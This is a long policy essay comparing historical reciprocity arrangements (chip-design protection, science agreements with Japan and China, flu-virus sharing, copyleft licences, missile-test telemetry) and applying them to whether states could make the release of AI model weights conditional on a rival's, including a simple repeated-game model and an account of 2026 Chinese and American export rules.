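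Japan promulgated its own chip law on May 31, 1985, less than seven months after the American act (WIPO Lex, *Act on the Circuit Layout of a Semiconductor Integrated Circuits*, 1985). The European Community took 25 months. The European Commission proposed a directive in December 1985, and the member governments adopted it on December 16, 1986. They gave themselves until November 7, 1987, to pass national laws, one day before American interim protection was due to end. Hoeren, in *Chip Protection in Europe*, calls this a "legislative race against time". By mid-1990 every member state except Greece had acted.

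By February 1987 the United States had given interim protection to chip designs from sixteen countries, all of them allies or friendly neutrals. Congress twice extended the temporary power to grant this protection, and in the *Semiconductor International Protection Extension Act of 1991* (1991) it credited the interim orders with "substantial and positive legislative developments" abroad. A proclamation in the Federal Register (1995) gave permanent protection to designs from Japan, Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the European Community.

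The European deadline is strong evidence that the condition affected when governments acted, but it's less clear that it changed what they would eventually have done. The American chip makers' association told the Senate hearing that it would be an error to attribute the foreign laws to the reciprocity rule, because any country with a chip industry wanted to protect it, but that underestimating the rule would be just as serious a mistake. This seems about right. Japan had plenty to protect, as its companies received 481 of the 1,263 registrations that the US Copyright Office issued in 1985.

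Countries with few chips of their own had little reason to respond. Ralph Oman, who ran the Copyright Office, told senators that India and Brazil were among the hardest to persuade in talks on a worldwide treaty. Goldberg recounts in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* that those talks produced a treaty in 1989 that no major chip-producing country could support.

Shortfalls in foreign protection were easy to notice. The Patent and Trademark Office held public hearings on most applications for interim protection, and American companies could use them to complain about trouble abroad. Donald Quigg, the commissioner, recalled that when American applicants seemed likely to face delays in Japan, his office contacted the Japanese embassy and the problem disappeared almost immediately. Officials could also compare laws clause by clause. Withholding protection did the United States almost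 no harm, because American firms lost no rights when a foreigner was denied protection.

But a foreign company could get American protection without any help from its government, by selling the chip first in the United States or by transferring its American rights to an American owner. The Copyright Office worried that this weakened foreign governments' incentive to act.

The United States got the reciprocity it asked for, but the right mattered less than its supporters had expected. The act let competitors study a protected design and use what they learned in an original one, and Goldberg reports that many in the industry thought this exception made the protection nearly meaningless. Chip companies brought hardly any lawsuits under the act. According to JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened*, the Copyright Office registered only a little over 1,000 designs between 2008 and 2012, fewer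 than in 1985 alone.

Hoeren objects that the American chip protection act used foreign designers as pawns to make their governments change their laws. He points out that Japan protected foreigners and its own citizens alike and still got American protection. Goldberg calls the American method "arm-twisting" and suspects that resentment of it made the treaty talks harder. European governments had copied the American condition but later dropped it for most of the world. The European Community's *Council Decision, 22/12/1994, No. 94/824* (1994) extended chip protection to nationals of every member of the new World Trade Organization without requiring anything in return.

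### Access to laboratories in Japan and the United States

In 1986, 23,334 researchers went from Japan to the United States and 3,633 went the other way, according to the National Academies. Japanese companies were then taking markets from American ones in cars, memory chips and consumer electronics. American officials complained that Japan sent people abroad to collect knowledge and turned it into products at home. They raised the imbalance at a conference in Kyoto that year and again in talks on a new science agreement, according to NISTEP, a Japanese government science policy institute.

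Ronald Reagan and the Japanese prime minister, Noboru Takeshita, signed the *Japan Science And Technology Agreement* on June 20, 1988. The two governments promised "comparable access" to their major publicly funded research programmes and facilities. They also agreed to offer substantial numbers of fellowships to each other's scientists and to make comparable efforts to get their own scientists to use them. Committees would meet every year, and officials could set up a task force to collect annual figures on how many researchers went each way. Either government could leave on six months' notice.

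Some of Reagan's advisers doubted his pact with Japan would work. Mervis's *Reagan Aides Question His Pact With Japan* quotes Deborah Wince of the White House science office, who said Japan had made promises before and not followed through. Nine years later the doubters looked largely right. In the National Research Council's *Maximizing U.S. Interests in Science and Technology Relations with Japan* (1997), a committee that had studied the relationship for several years found that many of the old asymmetries had "not fundamentally changed". It wanted Washington to use the agreement more actively and to develop ways of measuring progress, which suggests that no good measure existed yet.

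The annual figures could show an imbalance, but the agreement did not specify how large an imbalance was too large. The National Academies' *Goals of U.S.-Japan Science and Technology Cooperation* notes that the agreements with Japan set broad goals but no specific measures of progress. A Japanese official could claim, perhaps correctly, that Japan's public laboratories were as open as American ones, even though far fewer Americans worked in them.

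The agreement also covered the wrong laboratories, those doing publicly funded research. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Competitiveness Task Force*, the contacts that had most affected the two economies were mostly private, such as licences and joint engineering projects between companies. Much of what American engineers wanted to see in Japan was inside companies, and the Japanese government had not promised access to them.

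Some of the shortfall came from the American side, because few American scientists spoke Japanese or saw a career advantage in going. Pennisi's *NSF Program Taps Young Scientists To Forge Link With Japan* reports that the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, sent 25 graduate students to Japanese laboratories one summer and planned to send 50 the next. These numbers were small next to the 1986 gap of almost 20,000 people. The students enjoyed the program, but not many planned to go back. Even when a less open country offers places, foreigners may not take them up.

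The United States had no proportionate way to punish a shortfall under the agreement. It could complain in committee or end the agreement by giving notice. Ending it would have hurt American universities, which had Japanese researchers in their laboratories and some funding from Japanese companies.

The imbalance also did less harm than Americans had feared. By 1997 American companies had recovered in most of the industries that had caused the alarm, and Japan's advantages had shrunk. The National Research Council attributed this to American strength in innovation and in bringing new products to market. The flow of researchers was still lopsided during the recovery, so the United States evidently didn't need equal access to compete.

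Washington also sought reciprocity from foreign companies. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 let government laboratories sign joint research agreements with private firms. If a foreign-controlled firm applied, the laboratory's director was to consider, "as appropriate", whether the firm's home government let Americans make similar agreements there. In April 1987 Reagan widened the test with an executive order, *Facilitating Access to Science and Technology* (White House, 1987). Under the order, as reproduced in the U.S. Code (2011), agencies were to consult the US Trade Representative and give "appropriate consideration" to whether the foreign side offered comparable opportunities. They were also to consider how well its government protected American patents and copyrights, and whether it controlled exports of strategic technology.

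This mechanism is well designed on paper, because the laboratory can withhold something specific from one applicant and lose little itself. Some American officials had wanted to list the steps they expected from the Japanese government in return for access to the laboratories, and to take that list into the talks on the science agreement. But the law only required directors to consider reciprocity. It didn't define what counted as comparable, and a director who wanted a foreign partner's money or skill could consider reciprocity and sign anyway.

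Congress later wrote stricter tests for some programmes that helped to pay for companies' research. *Foreign Eligibility for U.S. Technology*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, says that every applicant had to show that its participation would serve American economic interests. Foreign-owned applicants also had to come from countries that treated American companies comparably. A programme could turn away a firm that failed either test. However, there is no well-documented case of a foreign government opening its own research programmes so that its companies could join American ones. For both the laboratories and the later programmes, the evidence shows only that the rules existed.

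### The agreement with China

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it about every five years. It covered exchanges between government agencies and gave American scientists Chinese data on earthquakes, weather and influenza. Cooperation was supposed to rest on "equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit", but American critics complained that China too often fell short on sharing data and respecting intellectual property, according to The Jakarta Post's *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (2024).

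Washington used the renewal of the U.S.-China Science and Technology Agreement as leverage. When the agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, the two governments extended it for six months at a time while they negotiated, then let it lapse in August 2024. On December 13, 2024, they signed a protocol that renewed it for five years and strengthened its provisions on transparency and data reciprocity. The renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie 2024). *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan 2024), published in a Chinese state magazine, reports that the excluded fields include artificial intelligence. The agreement still covers work such as climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality.

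China accepted new terms after the United States let the old ones expire, which is a modest success for withholding cooperation. But the two governments also made agreement easier by dropping the fields in which each most feared helping the other, so the new terms don't show whether China would reciprocate in the fields that matter most to the rivalry.

The evidence shows that a rule exists, but not whether China has since shared more data. No public accounting compares what Chinese agencies supplied before and after the change. Washington published the text in April 2025, and the event has "largely gone unnoticed", according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

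The United States may be asking for reciprocity just as access to Chinese research becomes valuable. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement probably benefited China more over the years, but that American scientists now stand to gain from Chinese research, which has become very good. If so, the United States would lose more by ending the agreement today than in 1990, which weakens its threat to do so.

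### Flu viruses for vaccines

Indonesia got much of what it wanted from far richer countries by withholding flu viruses. Since 1952, national laboratories had been sending flu viruses, free of charge, to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's experts tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to companies, which made vaccines and sold them mostly to rich countries.

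By early 2007, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The Indonesian health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, and Indonesians had no assurance that they could get or afford it. Indonesia stopped sending samples, arguing that a country owns the viruses found on its territory, as it owns its plants and animals under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

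Health officials elsewhere were alarmed because they could no longer properly monitor the world's most dangerous outbreak. In May 2011, after more than four years of negotiations, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which turned the old custom into an exchange with stated terms. Countries share viruses that might cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives them signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating about a tenth of its output in a pandemic or reserving a similar share for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network pay it a total of about $28 million a year, half of what it cost to run in 2010. A public database records where each sample goes.

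The companies signed contracts that the WHO estimates would supply more than 400 million doses in the next flu pandemic. These contracts are untested because there hasn't been a flu pandemic since the one that began in 2009, when rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. A government with a vaccine factory on its soil might block exports.

Indonesia had a strong bargaining position, since only it had the samples and flu viruses change, so the network needed new ones every year. It also took a risk, because if the virus had begun to spread easily between people, Indonesians would have been the first to die from the delay in noticing.

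This leverage is weaker now because the framework covers physical samples, and a company can avoid the contract by making a vaccine virus from a genetic sequence posted online. When a new bird flu, H7N9, appeared in China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its sequence, and laboratories abroad began building vaccine strains from synthetic genes before any sample had reached them. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement that applies the same bargain to other diseases, but they left the terms of that bargain to an annex for later negotiation.

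### Copyleft

Programmers developed a form of reciprocity that doesn't require diplomacy. Richard Stallman, who began writing a free operating system in 1984, worried that companies would improve his programs and keep the improvements secret, so in 1989 he published the General Public License (GPL). The GPL uses copyright to require sharing, an approach called copyleft. Anyone may use, change and pass on the program, but whoever distributes a changed version must offer its source code (the form that programmers can read and edit) on the same terms. A company that refuses loses its permission to distribute the program and can be sued for copyright infringement.

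The GPL produced results early. NeXT, the company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, extended Stallman's compiler to handle another programming language and hoped to keep its extension closed. By Stallman's account, the licence forced it to publish the code. In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular wireless router from Linksys, which Cisco had just bought, contained Linux and other GPL programs. Cisco had not offered the source code, but released it after complaints, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a free router system still in wide use. A Munich court enforced the GPL against the Dutch firm Sitecom in 2004, and a Shenzhen court enforced it in a 2021 dispute between two Chinese companies.

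Detecting a breach takes some skill, but anyone can buy a finished product and look for the recognisable traces that programs leave in it. Unusually, publishing the code doesn't end the copyright holder's leverage, because they can still withhold permission years later. Code is exchanged for code, so nobody has to argue about relative value.

Companies have found ways around the GPL's sharing rule as well as obeying it. The ordinary GPL applies to distribution, so a company that runs a modified program on its own servers and sells only the service doesn't have to share its changes. A later licence, the Affero GPL, closes this gap, and Google responded by forbidding its staff to use software under it. In October 2018 the database company MongoDB adopted an even stricter licence aimed at cloud companies. Three months later Amazon launched a database that accepted the same commands as MongoDB's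 but didn't use the newly licensed code. Apple funded a compiler under a permissive licence and now ships it instead of Stallman's GPL-licensed one.

Copyleft gets code back from companies that have no good alternative to the program and can't avoid distributing it. A company that can afford to write a replacement often does. Nobody knows how many improvements copyleft has made public that companies would otherwise have kept secret, since many firms also publish their changes to permissively licensed programs because maintaining a private version is expensive.

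### Missile-test data

Enemies have also made reciprocity work for a while. During a test, a missile radios back measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use, called telemetry. The other country can pick up these signals with ships, aircraft and ground stations and, if they aren't encrypted, estimate things like how much weight the missile can carry.

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to regulate the encryption of missile test data in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which banned it only where it impeded verification. The two sides could argue indefinitely about which measurements mattered, and when the Soviet Union went on encrypting, the Reagan administration accused it of a violation. START I, signed in 1991, had a much simpler rule. It banned nearly all encryption of this data and required each country to hand over its recordings of a test flight within 65 days, with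 the information needed to read them.

Each government could check the recordings against what its own receivers had picked up, so it would probably have noticed a false one. If one stopped, the other could stop too, and would lose only data about its rival. The exchange began after the treaty took effect in December 1994 and continued until the treaty expired fifteen years later. The clearer rule helped, but so did the end of the Cold War, after which Russia had less to hide and needed good relations with Washington.

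By 2009 Russia was developing new missiles, while the United States was mostly testing old ones. Russian negotiators complained that exchanging all missile-test data taught the Americans more than it taught them. The US-Soviet student exchanges had the same problem, since equal numbers of students did not give each side equal knowledge. The next treaty, New START, took effect in February 2011. It kept the data exchange but limited it to an equal number of launches by each country, no more than five a year, and let the testing country choose which ones.

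In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States withheld some of its own data in March and its telemetry in June, and offered to resume sharing if Russia did. Russia didn't, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The two countries continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which protects both against mistaking a test for an attack.

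The American retaliation was proportionate and reversible, as textbooks recommend, but it did not persuade Russia to resume sharing data. Russia had stopped in order to penalize Washington over the war, not to get American data without giving any back, and it placed too little value on American telemetry to change its decision.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table scores the seven arrangements on four conditions that seem to matter: whether the giver can see what it gets in return, can compare that with what it gave, still has something valuable to withhold, and can bear the consequences of withholding it.

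| Arrangement | Parties | See it? | Compare it? | Still withhold? | Bear the cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip protection, 1984 | Allies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Japanese law within 7 months, European directive after 25 |
| US-Japan science, 1988 | Allies | Yes | No | Barely | Partly | Imbalance largely persisted |
| Federal laboratories, 1986 | Mostly allies | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | Only the rule is on record |
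| US-China science, 2024 | Rivals | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | New terms, effect unknown |
| Flu framework, 2011 | Nearly all states | Yes | Yes, by contract | Yes, but less now | At some risk | Firms signed, no pandemic yet |
| Copyleft, from 1989 | Competing firms | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many firms publish, some avoid it |
| Missile-test data, 1994 to 2023 | Rivals | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Worked for years, then ended |

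Seven cases scored by judgement can't prove much, and people tend to write about arrangements that either succeeded or caused a quarrel. But the pattern is fairly clear. The arrangements that produced a documented return meet all four conditions at least roughly, and the agreement with Japan fails two.

Seeing what the other side gives in return isn't enough to tell whether it has kept its promise. American officials could count Japanese and American researchers accurately, but they couldn't say when Japan had broken its promise because they couldn't say what number would have been fair. The two sides can still exchange different things if they agree on a rate in advance. The flu framework set a rate between a virus sample and a tenth of a factory's output before anyone needed the vaccine, so once a company has signed, nobody has to decide what a virus is worth.

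In the successful cases, the giver also controlled a supply the other side would keep needing. Flu viruses mutate, companies design new chips, and armies test missiles every year. Copyleft is the exception, because the giver keeps a legal right over code that everyone already has. It also mattered whether the giver could make a limited threat. Washington could deny chip protection to one country or withhold one year's missile data, but under the Japanese agreement it could only end the whole arrangement.

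The difference in speed depends partly on how much withholding harms the country that does it. Americans lost nothing by denying protection to a foreign chip design, so the threat was easy to believe, and Japan acted within seven months. Indonesia's threat was dangerous to Indonesia itself, so rich countries could hope that it would give in, and they took more than four years to agree.

The conditions all concern the side that gives, but a rule that meets them can still fail if the other side has alternatives. Foreign chip makers could qualify by selling first in America, Amazon could write its own database, and a vaccine maker can now start from a published sequence. A threat to withhold something is stronger the longer the other side would have to wait for a substitute. Russia could do without American telemetry, so it needed no substitute.

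Most of these successes happened among allies, or among companies that a court could punish. Japan and the European Community competed hard with the United States over chips, but they depended on it for their defence and sold it many goods. None of the three had to fear that another's better-protected chip industry would be used against it in a war. The chip act is therefore weak evidence that a similar rule would get a hostile government to reciprocate.

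Of the seven mechanisms, only the missile-test exchange has a long record of success between rivals. The two governments exchanged small amounts of the same kind of information, which each could check for itself, about weapons both already wanted to limit. The declassification of fusion research in 1958 also led a rival to reciprocate, though nobody had made that a condition. When an exchange became contentious, the rival governments kept it going by narrowing it. Russia and the United States cut theirs from all test flights to five a year, and China and the United States removed artificial intelligence from their science agreement.

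## Making the release of model weights conditional on a rival's

The arrangements that worked in the past let the giver see what it received in return and withhold the next delivery if it received too little. A state could apply this to AI by allowing its developers to release the weights of their next flagship model only if the rival's developers also released theirs. A simple model of repeated exchange shows when such a bargain could last.

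### Release as a repeated exchange

Suppose two states decide, with each new generation of models, whether to release the weights of their best one. A state that releases loses c, mostly through lost sales and a shorter lead, and the other state gains b. If both release, each gets b − c. With c = 2 and b = 5, mutual release gives each state 3, but a state that receives without releasing gets 5. In a single round neither releases, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

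Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats loses its rival's later releases. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Each state releases until the other fails to, and then stops for good. A state that keeps the bargain gets b − c in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets b once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

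(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or more simply δ ≥ c/b

With the example numbers the threshold is 0.4. At δ = 0.8, keeping the bargain is worth 15 and cheating is worth 5.

The value of δ depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government might value the next generation of models at 90 percent of this one, but see an even chance that a war, a ban or a decisive breakthrough will end the exchange before then. Its δ would then be 0.45, which is barely enough.

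The same ratio gives the lowest level of reciprocity a state should accept. If the rival returns a share r of what it receives, the giver earns rb − c in each round. This is better than the 0 it would earn under mutual closure as long as r is above c/b, or 40 percent in the example. A rival who knows this can return just 41 percent, which leaves the giver with 0.05 a round and the rival with 4.18. The giver could hold out for more by threatening to stop, and the rival ought to take the threat seriously because the giver would lose almost nothing by stopping.

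A state gains more from cheating when its rival takes longer to notice. If it can use the rival's weights without releasing its own for m rounds before the rival reacts, the condition for cooperation becomes δᵐ ≥ c/b. When c/b is 0.4, δ must be at least 0.63 with a delay of two rounds and about 0.8 with a delay of four.

The argument so far assumes that the two states are alike, but the United States and China are not. Each state compares what it loses by releasing a model with what it gains from its rival's release, so the state with the better models gives up more and gets less. Suppose the United States loses 2 by releasing a flagship model and gains only 1 from a Chinese flagship, because American laboratories already have something stronger. The threshold is then 2, and since δ can't exceed 1, the bargain isn't worthwhile for the United States however patient it is, and the leader needs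 some other reason to take part.

### When release pays by itself

Adoption abroad could be that reason. If it gives the releasing state a side benefit, a, whatever its rival does, the net cost of a release is c − a, and the threshold falls to (c − a)/b. In the American example, a side benefit of 1.5 would lower the threshold from 2 to 0.5.

If a is larger than c, the state gains from releasing even when the rival cheats and releases nothing. With a = 3 and c = 2, it earns 1 in every round by releasing alone. However, it loses its bargaining power, because the rival knows that the state would give up 1 a round if it carried out a threat to stop releasing. The more a state gains from releasing alone, the less it can use that threat to get concessions.

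China seems to be close to this position. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) says that publishing the largest models changes little for Chinese security, because few people have the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, which does, has better models of its own. That suggests a small c. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor also quoted there, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which would add to a. Zhang is expressing a hope and offers no measurement, but many Chinese firms evidently expect to gain from releasing.

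If a state also cares about relative gains, with the weight k from Grieco's formula, its loss from releasing rises to (1 + k)(c − a) + kb. The value of the rival's release becomes (1 + k)b + k(c − a), because the state also counts the rival's loss. The threshold is the state's loss from releasing divided by the value of the rival's release. The table uses c = 2 and b = 5 for both states.

| Weight on relative gains (k) | Threshold with no side benefit | Threshold with a side benefit of 3 |
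|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | None, because release pays by itself |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The middle column shows that fear of the rival makes mutual release harder to sustain. At k = 1, a state has to value the next round at least three quarters as much as this one, and should accept no less than a 75 percent return. The right-hand column shows that fear also makes the threat to stop releasing credible again. Once k rises above 0.25, a state no longer gains by releasing alone, so its rival has reason to believe that it would stop. A government that fears its rival can therefore bargain more credibly than one that cares only about its own gains, but it will find fewer bargains worth keeping.

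### Weights and the conditions that worked before

Model weights meet some of the same conditions as the older mechanisms. A release is public, and anyone can test the model within weeks. Flagship models, like flu virus samples, also go out of date quickly, so a state always has a new one to hold back.

It is much harder for a state to see which models its rival withholds than which it publishes. A state could satisfy a like-for-like rule by passing off its second-best model as its flagship. One remedy is to apply the rule to models on sale, which outsiders can test through the developer's service. For example, each state might publish the weights of any model its firms have had on sale for a year. But this would reward firms that keep their best models for their own staff, and those models may matter most if AI is speeding up AI research.

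A state can't take back a past release, so it can punish a rival that breaks the deal only by withholding future models. If China withholds its next model to punish the United States, Brazil and Singapore don't get it either, and neither do the Chinese factories that would have used it, unless the developer shares it privately at home.

Private firms decide whether to release model weights, and their preferences differ. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted more revenue from paid access. A government can promise a rival that it will permit a release, but to promise that a release will happen, it would need to subsidize firms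 or order them to publish.

### What Beijing did in 2026

The Straits Times reported that officials discussed limits on both open and closed models in the commerce ministry's summer talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, though any limits might apply only to future models. They also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the options ranged from simple licences for weaker models to close monitoring of stronger ones.

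Chinese lawyers had already discussed something similar. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only file a notice for basic open-source technology, would undergo a security review for frontier technology, and would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws in computer systems.

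The draft that followed on October 16 restricted open weights much less than the talks had suggested. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese firms may export only with a licence or not at all. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The ban would cover AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself, while AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

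The draft treats some ways of sending AI abroad differently from others. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reported it.

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open source or papers | No control |
| A firm newly releases it as open source | Automatic licence or similar easy terms |
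| Foreigners use a model through an API, app, website or online software | No control |
| A light version runs on the user's own device | No control |
| A firm runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easy terms |
| A firm installs a restricted model locally for use abroad | Ordinary export controls |

A Chinese firm could therefore publish a restricted model worldwide more easily than it could install an unpublished one for a single foreign bank. The ministry wants firms to be able to release open models almost as soon as they report them, according to *Commerce Ministry Details Revision of China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua.

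The easy terms presumably apply only to restricted technology, since firms can't get a licence for anything on the prohibited list. This could matter for models that are good at hacking. The ministry says the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology, so the release of a model like GLM-5.3 might depend on whether officials treat its weights as a product or as the technology itself. If they chose the latter, they could stop a release without amending the catalogue.

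As of early December, the catalogue still appears to be a draft. The ministries took comments until November 15. Under the one part already in force, firms have had to register with the commerce ministry since October 16 before exporting any of the listed technologies, and must do so until the final version takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, but *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press, describes a completed registration. MiniMax's registration covers both open release and foreign licensing, for some recent models and some it has yet to launch.

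### What Washington did

The US Commerce Department restricted hosted access, which China's draft does not cover. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they issued the June 12 licensing order, which led Anthropic to switch off both models. They lifted the controls on Fable, the version for the general public, after new safeguards were in place. In early July, Mythos, which Anthropic built for security professionals, was still available only to selected American organisations.

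Washington has less power over published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it. Officials can still put pressure on American developers, as the June order shows, but they have no comparable power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

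The House committees' investigation ended in November with five groups of recommendations. The committees want the United States to build an American alternative to Chinese models, find out which models American companies are running, share information about threats, punish the illicit extraction of American models' abilities, and set lasting rules with allies. None of these is an offer to Beijing, which makes sense because the committees regard China's openness as the problem and have little reason to bargain for more of it.

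### Reciprocity or parallel closure?

Under a reciprocal restriction, the other side knows what it has to do to get the restriction lifted, as Japan did with chip designs. Neither Washington nor Beijing offered such terms in 2026. Washington relaxed its June order because of safeguards at an American company, not because of anything China did. China's commerce ministry called its revision routine and said it did not target any country.

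There are some signs that China is responding to the United States. Officials in Beijing worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese computer systems, and the draft puts AI that writes malicious code on the prohibited list. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, complained to Global Times that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and said the catalogue would help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best technology. He objected to unequal exchange but didn't say what a fairer exchange would be.

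"Parallel closure" is the better description, although it exaggerates China's part. Both governments tightened their control over dangerous abilities for their own reasons, but Beijing kept an easy route for open weights. The ministry's explanation makes only one benefit conditional on membership in a group. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that Xi Jinping announced in July, are to get extra help with technology exports for training, sharing and common rules.

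Still, if the draft becomes law, it will give China a control that a conditional policy would need. New open releases of restricted technology will require a licence, and even if the government grants licences automatically at first, it could later stop. Beijing could then slow its firms' releases when it wanted something from Washington, and speed them up again afterwards. Nothing in the ministry's statements suggests that it plans to do this.

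In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. These agreements resemble the missile-launch notifications that outlasted New START, in that each side benefits when the other avoids a dangerous mistake.

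### Timing releases to a rival's

In the most direct form of conditional release, a state would let its firms release the weights of a new flagship model only after its rival's firms had released a comparable one. Nobody seems to have publicly worked out such a scheme. The argument for it is that the two sides would take turns, so neither would give away two generations in a row without a return, and a state that cheated would gain at most one release. The two sides could also start with models they would lose little by releasing, such as ones a year behind the frontier, and move to newer ones if both kept their word.

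Published proposals make release depend on danger rather than on what a rival does. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which developers decide how open to be after assessing the risks and demonstrating safety. The Chinese tiers follow the same logic. Such a safety rule would conflict with a timed exchange whenever a rival published a dangerous model, because the exchange would call for a matching release that the rule would forbid. The safety rule should take priority, so any timed exchange would need an exemption for dangerous models, which a state could abuse to avoid its turn.

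Even a sincere government could get the exemption wrong. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgments will be mistaken, and a dangerous model released by mistake spreads worldwide. Timing releases to match a rival's would also leave less time for testing.

An American offer to publish if China does would also gain Washington nothing, because China is already publishing. Beijing could more sensibly threaten to stop, but that would hurt its own firms first. Chinese companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and limit the adoption of their models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The leading American laboratories would hardly notice the loss, so the pressure on Washington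 would have to come from companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb.

### Licences that require something back

A developer could publish weights under a copyleft-style license that requires anyone who improves them to publish the result. Under such a license, Cursor would have had to release the weights of Composer 2, which it built on a Moonshot model. Supporters could fairly say that the developer gets improvements back without any diplomacy, and that the terms are set by the developer, who knows the model best.

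Chinese developers have begun to ask for money in return for open weights. Moonshot now requires large hosting businesses to sign separate agreements, which help to pay for its next model and are probably more useful to it than a copy of another company's customer-service system.

A duty to publish improvements would be hard to enforce. Copyleft relies on copyright, and it is legally unsettled whether copyright protects weights. The licence would also have to cover hosted use, as the Affero GPL does. Breaches would be hard to spot, as the case of Composer 2 showed, and a rival laboratory could distil the model into one of its own and deny the connection.

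Such a licence would also make the model less attractive. The industry letter against broad restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, praises open weights because they let customers own the value they create with AI. Few of those customers would build on a model if they had to publish whatever they trained into it, so the licence would reduce the side benefit that makes release worthwhile. It also wouldn't reach the models that matter most to a rival state, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't build their flagships on Chinese weights.

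### Coalitions of open states

Several states could promise one another to release their weights. In the model, if three states take part and each release is worth 5 to each of the others, a state that cheats loses two future streams of models instead of one, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. This assumes that the models differ enough to be worth having separately, since three similar chatbots are worth little more than one.

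Europeans have a particular reason to want such a coalition. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open models would merely replace one dependency with another. A group of countries that paid for a good open model together would control their own supplier. The House committees' call to work with allies could lead in a similar direction. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns Washington that domestic rules penalising open models would give up leadership in them to other countries.

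Published weights reach everyone, so the coalition could not withhold them from the rival outside it or from a member that cheated. The coalition could share weights privately instead, but then it would not be open, and a copy might leak from any member. It would do better to reserve other benefits for members, such as shared computing centres, training data, staff training or early access for security teams. China's organisation seems to work this way, since the promised help goes to members while anyone may download the models.

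### Exchanging safety research only

Rival states could also exchange AI safety research instead of bargaining over weights. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, argue that the safety of open-weight models is an unusually good subject for American and Chinese cooperation. Researchers in either country can inspect a published model, so neither government has to trust the other's account of it. Both governments want open models to thrive, and a serious accident with one could turn the public in both countries against them. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly, share concerns and good practice, and perhaps later agree on common standards and limits.

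Some of the two countries' work on model risks already overlaps. China's internet regulator urged developers in 2025 to assess the security flaws of open models more carefully, and a government-affiliated Chinese think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. CAISI, a US government body, tests Chinese models. Comparing methods would require little of either side.

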